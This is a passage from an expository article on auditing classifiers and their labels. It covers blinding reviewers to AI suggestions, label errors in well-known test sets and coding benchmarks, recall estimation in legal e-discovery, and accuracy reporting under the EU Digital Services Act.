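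Reviewers in an audit should therefore not see the classifier's label, its score, or any words it has highlighted. This is another reason to shuffle flagged and unflagged messages together. The same applies to an expert who rechecks disputed items. If the expert sees only messages that reviewers called harmful and the filter did not flag, the expert can work out how both labelled them, so the auditor should mix in other messages.

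Using another model's suggestions would not solve the problem. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, which was closer than either model's match with the unaided people's labels. A reviewer who follows Llama's suggestions will therefore probably give labels closer to GPT-4's as well.

If an auditor's existing labels were made with suggested answers, the simplest check is to have new reviewers label a random part of the set without seeing the suggestions. Buyers can at least ask how a vendor's reviewers worked. Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times includes this among the questions organisations should ask anyone selling a "human-reviewed" system.

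### Factual labels

The experiments on tweets and conversations asked for judgements on which people can reasonably differ. In surveys, answers about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than answers about facts, partly because people often form an opinion only when asked. But question order has also changed how people report facts, such as crimes against them, disabilities and even their race.

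Suggested answers also affect factual reports. When survey researchers remind people of their last answer and ask for an update, people tend to say it still applies. Interviewers who update pre-filled records also underreport errors in them.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a labelling task with known correct answers. 2,784 American crowd workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against ten tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, though the researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors themselves.

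The workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule in the instructions. If reviewers of the message filter overturned only 31% of its misses, and confirmed every harmful message it caught, they would estimate its sensitivity at about 97% instead of its true 90%.

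However, the experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some of the workers' mistakes clearly didn't come from deferring to the AI. On one table, only 21% of workers accepted the suggested figure, which was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge.

The experiment does show that people save effort on factual questions. Beck and colleagues required half the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but made fewer false corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference in a regression. The requirement could still distort an audit of the AI, because missed errors make the AI look better and false corrections make it look worse.

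Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, but this had no clear effect on how well workers handled the remaining seven.

### Choosing, paying and instructing reviewers

Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but more money also can't help people apply a rule they don't understand. Earlier studies of performance pay have had conflicting results, and higher fixed pay has not consistently improved labels either. Eckman (2025) advises researchers to pay labellers adequately, but fairness and recruitment seem better reasons to do so than accuracy.

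The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Among the many workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these workers may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may overlook errors when they check AI systems. Hiding the suggestions should also reduce this problem.

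Labellers' backgrounds affect their labels most clearly when the question is a matter of opinion. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. Background can also affect factual labels when the evidence is unclear. In another study they cite, labellers in the United States were more likely than those in India to see a bird in ambiguous pictures.

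Labellers also choose which tasks to accept. A cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes may be more willing than others to label photographs of bike lanes, and quicker to see a violation in them. In a keynote talk, Eckman (2025) presented a method that reweights labels so that the mix of labellers matches a population. The method can only correct for recorded characteristics, and she left open which population to use.

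Instructions can shift labels across a whole group of annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who had to think about their own relevant experience before rating harmful scenarios with 44 who did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with this step and 2.78 without it. Ratings rose whether or not people had lived experience of the subject, and they differed more by instruction than by lived experience. Ratings of the same scenario also varied more with the added step, though this may be partly because that group was larger. The experiment can't show which ratings were closer to the truth, if there is one.

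Survey respondents who see only common examples of a category tend to leave out the uncommon ones. Similarly, if the instructions for an audit illustrate harm only with the usual insults and threats, reviewers may overlook unusual kinds of harm, which the filter probably misses too.

Published work gives auditors little help with such choices. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which reviewed the literature on label quality, reports difficulty finding papers that described the decisions labelling teams make. Kern and colleagues suspect that poor documentation also explains some of the trouble researchers had recreating CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two well-known collections of labelled images.

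## Observed quality of real labelling projects and published test sets

Many things change at once in ordinary labelling work, whereas an experimenter can vary one at a time. Records of ordinary work are therefore better evidence of how much quality varies than of why it varies.

### Three reviewers and seven batches of tweets

One of the most detailed records of a labelling project comes from the University of Pretoria, where three students, all native speakers, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They first practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500 over ten weeks. The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the other two. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, analysed the time of every label.

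Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.82 in the fourth, then dropped to 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh and last. Over the whole project it was 0.76, which is "excellent" on one common scale. This version of kappa is calculated as if people guessing at random would use every label equally often, so with five labels, 0.92 means that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets, and 0.60 means about 68%. If every tweet has one right label, the students' average error rate on the last batch must have been at least 16%.

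The evidence for fatigue, the most obvious explanation, is weak. Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had stopped paying attention, and found that their runs of identical labels grew longer as the project went on. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. But about 15% of the final labels were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and with that mix, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance. A mix of 10%, 35% and 55% would produce runs of nearly 1.8. A student who had started to call doubtful tweets neutral would therefore have longer runs even while reading every tweet carefully.

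Speed doesn't explain the decline either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't. They took more and longer breaks in the later batches, so tiredness within a long session, the kind measured in controlled studies, seems an unlikely cause. Boredom over ten weeks is more plausible, and so is pressure from other work, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines.

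The strongest pattern was in how far apart the students had labelled the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases. They recommend short deadlines for each batch or sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together.

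I don't think the table can support that advice, because the gaps were longer in later batches. They averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that made the late batches worse would also make long gaps look harmful. The natural check is to compare short and long gaps within the same batch. The paper doesn't do this, though the timestamps have been released.

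The students may also have worked together. At ten seconds a tweet, a student who is 10% slower than another falls a minute behind after 60 tweets, so it is hard to see how three people stayed within a minute of each other on 901 tweets unless they kept pace on purpose. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the line between negative and neutral as ambiguous in Setswana political talk, yet pairs of students agreed on about 98% of these tweets. Agreement also fell sharply once the gap between their labels passed a minute, then stayed level for up to a day, which looks more like people conferring than judgement drifting with time. The tool hid the labels but couldn't stop students from talking. If they did talk, the 0.98 figure is weak evidence of label quality, because shared sessions would raise agreement by making the labels less independent.

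The later tweets may also have been harder. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently software identified it as Setswana, but neither measures irony, which the paper names as a main source of confusion. The paper also recommends mixing some tweets from the training round into every later batch. This would help to show whether the tweets got harder or the students changed, because the repeated tweets stay the same. Reporting kappa for each batch, another of the paper's recommendations, requires no extra labelling and would have revealed the decline here.

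### Wrong labels in ten well-known test sets

High agreement does not show that the labels are right, so someone has to recheck them. In the best-known check of published test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten collections of images, text and sound. One collection held 50 million drawings, so they could not check every item by hand.

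Northcutt and colleagues had a classifier predict the label of each item without having trained on that item. An algorithm called confident learning then used these predictions to estimate how often each class had been mistaken for each other class, and flagged the items whose labels looked least plausible. Five crowd workers judged each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample was judged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

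| Test set | Items | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |

The label error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, and the highest rate was about 10%, in the set of drawings. These are minimum figures because the crowd workers saw only flagged items.

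For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also asked experts to review 934 images that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since 89% of all the images were unflagged, the overall error rate is about 19%, and three-quarters of the errors were in unflagged images.

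The overall error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. More than half of the errors in the unflagged images were photographs that fitted both the original label and another one. Excluding such photographs lowers the overall rate to about 9%.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, despite the word "destabilize" in their paper's title. The ranking changed dramatically only on the images whose labels were clearly wrong. On those images, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. They think larger models learn the labellers' habits more thoroughly, including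 their mistakes. A model that repeats the mistakes in the test labels gets too high a score.

The reversal is probably exaggerated. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images, so this subset consists largely of images for which a ResNet-50 already scored the corrected label above the original. Similar models therefore have an advantage on it, and ResNet-50 itself came second. All of these models are long out of date, but the problem of shared mistakes does not depend on their age.

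### Why suspicious items give the wrong rate

The re-checks that drew attention in 2026 concern answer keys and software tests, which are similar to class labels. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model writes a fix for a described software problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix is right. A test that rejects a correct fix wrongly lowers the model's score, just as a reviewer does by marking a correct decision as an error. But a bad test may reject one model's correct fix and accept another's, so its effect depends on which model is being scored.

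OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

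It is tempting to conclude that more than half of SWE-bench Verified is broken. But flawed tests make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain far more flawed tests than the benchmark as a whole. If suspicious items make up a share f of the set, the overall error rate is

overall rate = f · (rate among suspicious items) + (1 − f) · (rate among the rest).

For SWE-bench Verified, the first term is 0.276 × 59.4% = 16.4%. The second term is unknown because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

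Few of the tests for those problems are probably too strict, because o3 solved the problems consistently. Some could easily be too lenient, and a search through failures is unlikely to find those. A model can also pass an unfairly strict test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes.

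OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those were reviewed further. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27% of the public tasks). A review by five engineers per task found 249 (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

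| Set | Suspicious items as a share of the set | Errors among suspicious items | Errors in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11% | 41% | about 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 28% | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 39% | 70% or 87% | 27% or 34%, if the rest are sound |

The SWE-bench Pro estimate could undercount broken tasks, because the 445 unflagged tasks may contain more of them. It could also overcount them, because the engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks, and people who expect to find a fault are quicker to see one. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the review would have helped with both problems.

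Not every broken task is unfairly hard. The best model had passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Some of these presumably had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. This is a share of all the problems, so it can be compared with the last column of the table but not with the 59.4%. The share of wrong answers in the key may be lower, because an error in a problem does not always change its answer.

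*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes three checks of TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention, such as a person and an employer. The dataset's creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A second team found errors in about 50% of a smaller, biased sample. A third team inspected the whole dataset and put the error rate at 23.9%.

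I think this is mainly a lesson about the standards used to judge labels, though Klie and colleagues take it as a lesson in using large enough samples. If 20 of 300 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 10%, so far below 23.9% that chance can't explain the gap. Either the first and third teams judged the labels differently or the 300 items were unrepresentative, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

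Even a small blind check will find a large labelling fault. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) assembled clips of Tamil telephone calls to teach voice assistants when a speaker has finished. A simple rule first labelled a clip "finished" if the other person spoke next, and "unfinished" if the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript. A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing these labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The rule recorded whether the speaker went on talking, which is different from whether the utterance was finished, because a speaker can complete one sentence and still mean to continue with another.

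Santhoshkumar replaced the rule's labels with those of a Gemini model, which matched the listener's on 97.5% of the clips, and estimates that 97.1% of the labels are now right. Both figures rest on one person who heard each clip once. Three of the listener's labels were found to be wrong because all seven models under test disagreed with them. Correcting these labels could only raise the models' scores. Without the corrections, Gemini's labels would have matched the listener's on about 96% of the clips.

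### What papers say about their labels

Few readers will recheck a data set, so most rely on what its creators report. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text data sets. About half of the papers used people to label, write or check the material, and only 18% of those gave an error rate. The median reported rate was 6%, which is too high for any of the strict certificates discussed earlier.

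Most of these error rates came from samples, with a median size of 200. Klie and colleagues found no paper that justified its sample size statistically, and many used a round number. If 12 of 200 labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues suggest checking at least 500 items, which gives a margin of about two percentage points when the true rate is 5%.

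About half of the papers reported agreement between reviewers, and half of those gave the number without interpreting it. Some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". For 46% of the labelling projects, the paper did not clearly explain how several people's labels were combined into one.

Klie and colleagues rated quality control as excellent in about 25% of the papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. Subpar papers reported no agreement between labellers, checking or other control, except perhaps combining several people's labels. The first author alone assigned the ratings, and some projects surely did more than they reported. But the sample leaned towards popular data sets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues regard their results as optimistic.

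Papers that use people to judge a model's output resemble an audit more closely. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer model-written texts, such as summaries and dialogues.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
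| Instructions to reviewers | about 50% |
| Agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| How disagreements were resolved | about 30% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median sample was 170 items, usually with two or three reviewers. If a system made no errors on 170 items, an evaluator could claim with 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 1.8%. If people preferred a system half the time, the margin of error would be 7 or 8 points either way. A sample of this size may be enough to show a large improvement over an older system, but many of the differences papers report are smaller.

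Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, however brief, so these shares are generous. Their labels were only moderately reliable. On five test papers, the three assistants matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Elsewhere the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for what seems to be the same comparison. Differences of a few points between rows of the table therefore mean little, but a practice recorded at 0% is unlikely to be common.

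Reporting of agreement may have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a 2019 review in which 18% of 135 papers included an analysis of agreement. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 44 papers on long summaries and found agreement figures in 12 of them (27%). The rise to 46% is only suggestive because the three reviews chose their papers differently.

Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also used judge models, and some used people to check the judge. At one conference, the share of papers in which people and a judge model rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. In these papers, any mistake in the human labels carries over into the evaluation of the judge model, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how researchers described those labels.

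## Audits in practice: legal document review and content moderation

The creators of a data set can decide how carefully to check its labels. A company in a lawsuit has an opponent who may challenge its check, and online platforms in the European Union must by law report how accurate their automated moderation is. Both the company and the platforms have to estimate how much a classifier missed in a huge set of unread items, and they do much of the measuring themselves.

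### Sampling the discarded documents

In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers call this discovery and the relevant documents "responsive". They used to read everything, but in large cases they now often use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier learns from lawyers' decisions and picks out the documents worth reading.

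A 1985 study shows why an opponent might not take the result on trust. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes the study, which examined a lawsuit over a San Francisco train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The lawyers thought their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they had found about 20%. The railway's staff had written about "the unfortunate incident", while the victims' side called it an accident or a disaster.

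In the usual test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share they find responsive is the elusion rate. Suppose a company hands over 20,000 responsive documents and discards 900,000. Its lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 discarded documents and find 12 that are responsive, an elusion rate of 0.5%. That implies 4,500 missed documents, so the estimated recall is 20,000 / 24,500, or about 82%. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate corresponds to recall between 72% and 90%.

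Even this interval depends on all 20,000 documents being responsive. If an independent expert would accept only 15,000 of them, the estimate falls to 77%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, criticises recall figures based only on testing the discarded documents. The review and the later test may follow different standards, for instance because the instructions changed or the reviewers left. The testers may also know that every document they see has already been rejected, which gives them a reason to reject it again.

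A better design came from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), a price-fixing case in which the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, set rules for how the parties should search their files. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes a test in which an expert on the case reads 500 documents that reviewers had marked responsive, 500 that they had marked non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody had read. The documents are mixed together, and the expert does not know which group each one came from.

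Suppose the groups contain 100,000, 100,000 and 800,000 documents, and the expert finds 450, 25 and 20 responsive ones in the respective samples. The estimates are then 90,000 responsive documents found, 5,000 wrongly rejected by reviewers and 8,000 left unread by the software. Recall is about 87%, with a margin of between three and four points. About a tenth of this collection is responsive, and the interval can be much wider when responsive documents are rarer. If the search had found only 9,000 responsive documents, and the expert found two more in a sample of 2,000 from 900,000 unread ones, estimated recall would be 91%, with an interval from about 73% to 99%, even if reviewers had wrongly rejected none.

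### Why recall intervals go wrong

Lawyers need a formula that turns counts from two or more piles of documents into an interval for recall, and the common formulas can be badly wrong. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 more among the 100,000 documents it leaves behind. True recall is 25%, but if an auditor samples 100 documents from each pile, the estimates average 31%. In about one audit in 21, the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore benefit from taking a small sample.

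He tested nine ways of computing an interval in simulations based on the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise in which teams searched the same large collections. The 95% confidence intervals that treated recall as a simple proportion of the relevant documents in the sample contained the true recall only 70% of the time. Intervals from the bell-curve approximation then in use contained it 86% of the time.

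The method he recommends achieved 95%. For each pile, it starts from a weak assumption about the share of relevant documents and updates it with the sample, which gives a range of plausible totals. A computer then draws a plausible total for each pile, calculates recall and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of these recall values.

The choice of interval method can decide whether a search passes. On one topic in 2009, a team's estimated recall was 86.5%. The bell-curve interval ran from 83% to 90% and Webber's from 62% to 88%, so only the first would support a claim of more than 80%. On another topic, the bell-curve method gave the same team an upper limit of 107%, although the team had missed documents already known to be relevant. Webber's intervals contain the true recall about 95% of the time on average, but the rate can be lower in some cases, and he recommends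 an exact method for anyone who needs a guaranteed minimum.

These results assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. In the example with 900,000 discarded documents, if reviewers wrongly marked just twelve of the 2,400 sampled documents as relevant, those errors would account for every apparent miss.

In 2010, Webber and colleagues proposed that a more authoritative reviewer recheck a random sample of the first reviewers' labels. The auditor then uses the error rates found in that sample to correct the estimate. The correction has its own sampling error, and the authoritative reviewer can also be wrong.

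The TREC organisers took a less laborious approach and let the teams appeal labels. In 2008, according to Roitblat and colleagues, teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels and won about 80% of the appeals. On one topic, the leading team's measured recall rose from about 42% to 62% after appeals. Appeals are a good way to find mistakes, but a team has no reason to appeal a mistake in its favour. The results therefore don't give an error rate for the labels as a whole, and the corrected scores may be too high.

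### Reviewing the same documents twice

The largest test of lawyers' consistency used documents from Verizon's purchase of MCI. The US Department of Justice had asked for documents about the merger, and 225 lawyers reviewed about 1.6 million of them. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document. About two years later, Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of five experienced reviewers relabel a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original labels. Two commercial software systems classified the whole collection.

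The kappa values below follow from the published counts, and the last row shows what a system would score if it found nothing.

| Second review | Marked responsive | Agreement with the first review | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24% | 76% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 29% | 72% | 0.15 |
| System C | 16% | 83% | 0.25 |
| System D | 17% | 84% | 0.29 |
| Mark nothing responsive | 0% | about 90% | 0 |

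Roitblat and colleagues conclude that software is no less accurate than a team of reviewers. Raw agreement is weak evidence for this, because marking no documents as relevant would have scored higher than either team or either system. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also favours the software. But one of the systems had learned partly from the two teams' labels, and both the teams and the systems were compared with the decisions of exhausted lawyers, few of whom knew much about the case.

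The two teams also disagreed with each other on 1,487 of the 5,000 documents. A senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the paper settled those disagreements. The final labels marked 955 documents as responsive. The original review, which cost $13.6 million, had found only 216 of them, so its recall against those labels was 23%.

Taking this figure at face value would be rash. The final labels included only 44% of the documents that the first review had marked responsive, but twice as many responsive documents overall, so the later reviewers probably read the request more broadly. Nobody rechecked the 580 documents that both teams had called responsive. The study shows that the two reviews applied very different standards, but not which was right, and Roitblat and colleagues say that they don't know which documents were truly relevant.

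Other comparisons found similar disagreement. When new reviewers at TREC in 2008 relabelled a small set of documents from earlier years, they marked as relevant 58% of those previously judged relevant and 18% of those previously judged irrelevant. Barnett and Godjevac compared seven groups of reviewers on one collection and found that agreement was low and no group was clearly better than the others.

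### What 385 or 2,400 documents can show

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare much of the industry's testing to the sale of quack remedies. They criticize the phrase "a margin of error of 5% at 95% confidence", which in practice means a random sample of 385 documents. A 2% margin requires about 2,400. Those margins are correct for the share of all documents that are responsive, but not for recall, which depends only on the responsive documents in the sample, and there may be very few of them.

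| Random sample | Share of collection that is responsive | Responsive documents in the sample | Approximate margin if recall is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 10% | about 39 | 13 points |
| 2,400 | 10% | 240 | 5 points |
| 385 | 1% | about 4 | too few to say |
| 2,400 | 1% | 24 | 16 points |

When 1% of the collection is responsive, the auditor needs to draw 38,500 documents to get 385 responsive ones, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). Grossman and Cormack say that samples of the usual sizes may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

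Their second complaint is about reviewers who know, or can guess, how someone previously coded the documents. They compare these reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the answer from the people who asked the questions. They argue that nobody can put any limit on the error with such reviewers.

They also object to testing only the software. In many cases lawyers first narrow the collection with keywords, then run the classifier, then read what it selects. If these three steps find 70%, 80% and 75% of the responsive documents that reach them, the whole process finds 42%, but a company that tests only the classifier can report 80%.

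Disagreement between reviewers limits how high recall and precision can measure in an audit. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reads every document and a second expert supplies the reference labels, the first will score about 65% for both recall and precision. Taking the majority view of three experts might raise both to 75%. So a company that promises 80% recall, measured blind by an independent expert, may be promising more than a careful human reading of every page would achieve. Grossman and Cormack think some methods that combine an expert with software can reach 70% to 80%.

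### The case for accepting a coarse estimate

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer certifies that the party made a reasonable inquiry, which is not certification in the statistical sense. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. At Verizon's price of $8.50 a document, labelling 2,400 documents would cost about $20,000. Labelling 38,500 would cost about $327,000, which would be hard to defend in a dispute over half a million dollars.

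Bauer (2018) argues that courts should not hold software to a higher standard than manual review, which is notoriously inconsistent and which opposing parties seldom ask to have validated. The point about consistency is fair, but it could equally be a reason to test manual review more. The protocol in the chicken case applies to both software and manual review.

EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from the perspective of the party handing over documents, says that a good review with 80% recall is very unlikely to miss any important fact. This could be true partly because the same fact can appear in several documents. If a fact appears in three documents and the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all three is less than 1%. But misses are often not independent. In the train case, a search for "accident" would miss every document in which people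 instead called it the "unfortunate incident". The argument also assumes 80% recall, which a small sample may be unable to establish.

A small sample can still reliably detect a search that missed most of the responsive documents. If a search found only 40% of them, a sample containing 24 responsive documents would almost never show that the search had found 19 or more, the number needed for an estimate near 80%. Courts and opposing parties can reasonably accept such a sample as a check for severe failure, provided that the reviewers are blind and nobody presents the result as proof that the search found 80%. Stating a target also carries a risk, since Lewis and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets.

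Grossman and Cormack would put less weight on testing each case. They say lawyers should use methods that have done well in published experiments and follow the tested procedure closely, just as doctors choose an antibiotic because trials showed that it works, without running a new trial on every patient. This would keep costs down in small cases. The approach works less well when a collection is unlike those in the experiments, and then a sample from the case itself is the only direct evidence of how well the method performs.

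The party that runs the search usually also picks the expert who labels the sample. In *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, a paper on how machine learning might change lawyers' tactics, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano mention the old tactic of interpreting a request in a hyper-technical way. An expert who reads the request that narrowly in an audit labels missed documents as non-responsive, which raises the measured recall. Blinding the expert does not prevent this. The parties would have to agree on what counts as responsive, ideally with examples, before anyone reads the sample.

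The same test works when a language model reads the documents, because recall is the share of the collection's relevant documents that were found, whatever method found them. But the blinding can fail in a new way, because the model can give a written reason for each decision. An expert who reads those reasons sees what the model decided, much like the crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

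### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to report on their content moderation once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For automated moderation, Article 15(1)(e) requires the reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means".

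The Digital Services Act doesn't say which measure of accuracy to use, whose labels count as correct, or which posts to test. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) shows how accuracy can mislead, using a simple filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. On 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic, the filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate.

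They argue that "accuracy" should therefore mean precision and recall. They draw on the EU's AI Act, which also requires accuracy, and on a footnote in expert guidelines that influenced the Act, which says that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application. They also connect precision and recall to rights that the Digital Services Act has to balance. Low precision means that a platform often removes lawful posts, which interferes with free expression, while low recall means that it often leaves up illegal hate speech, which fails the people targeted. A single combined score would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

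The statistical argument seems stronger than the legal one. A footnote to guidelines behind a different law is weak support for a legal duty, and recall on spam has little to do with discrimination. The reporting template that the European Commission was drafting at the time required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate".

Some platforms already publish a figure related to recall. Facebook has estimated how much of the content people see breaks its rules, for example two posts in 1,000 for hate speech. Wei and colleagues point out that multiplying such a share by the total number of posts gives the number of violations missed, which can be compared with the number removed. Both figures must count the same thing. If the share is based on views, a popular post counts many times in it but only once among the removals.

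### A cheaper way to estimate recall

Precision is easy to estimate from a sample of removed posts, so Wei and colleagues concentrate on the posts left up. They sample these in groups, as auditors do in other stratified designs, but use a second classifier to form the groups. The second classifier scores every visible post, and the auditor divides the posts by score into groups of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each group. The remaining labels then go mostly to the groups where the pilot found a mixture of violations and acceptable posts:

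labels for group h = n · N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k,

where n is the total number of labels, N_h is the size of the group and σ_h measures how mixed it is. A group in which almost nothing breaks the rules needs few labels. The estimated share of violations among all visible posts is the average over the groups, weighted by size:

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) · p̂_h.

Multiplying p̂ by the number of visible posts estimates the number of misses, which is then used to calculate recall. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias it, because people still decide every label used in the estimate.

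In the simulation, 4.1% of the comments that passed the keyword filter were toxic. Estimating this share to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 labels on randomly sampled comments, and would place the filter's recall between 29% and 38%. The best grouped designs needed about half as many labels. A real audit would probably not reduce the number further, because the simulation included ideal designs that use information no auditor has. When violations are as rare as one post in 1,000, random sampling needs about 96,000 labels for the same relative precision, and halving that still leaves about 48,000.

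Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums in December 2022, with 400 labels per forum. They assumed that every removal by moderators was correct, so the recall figures are upper limits.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Random labels needed | Grouped labels needed | Saving | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 10% |
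| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 84% |

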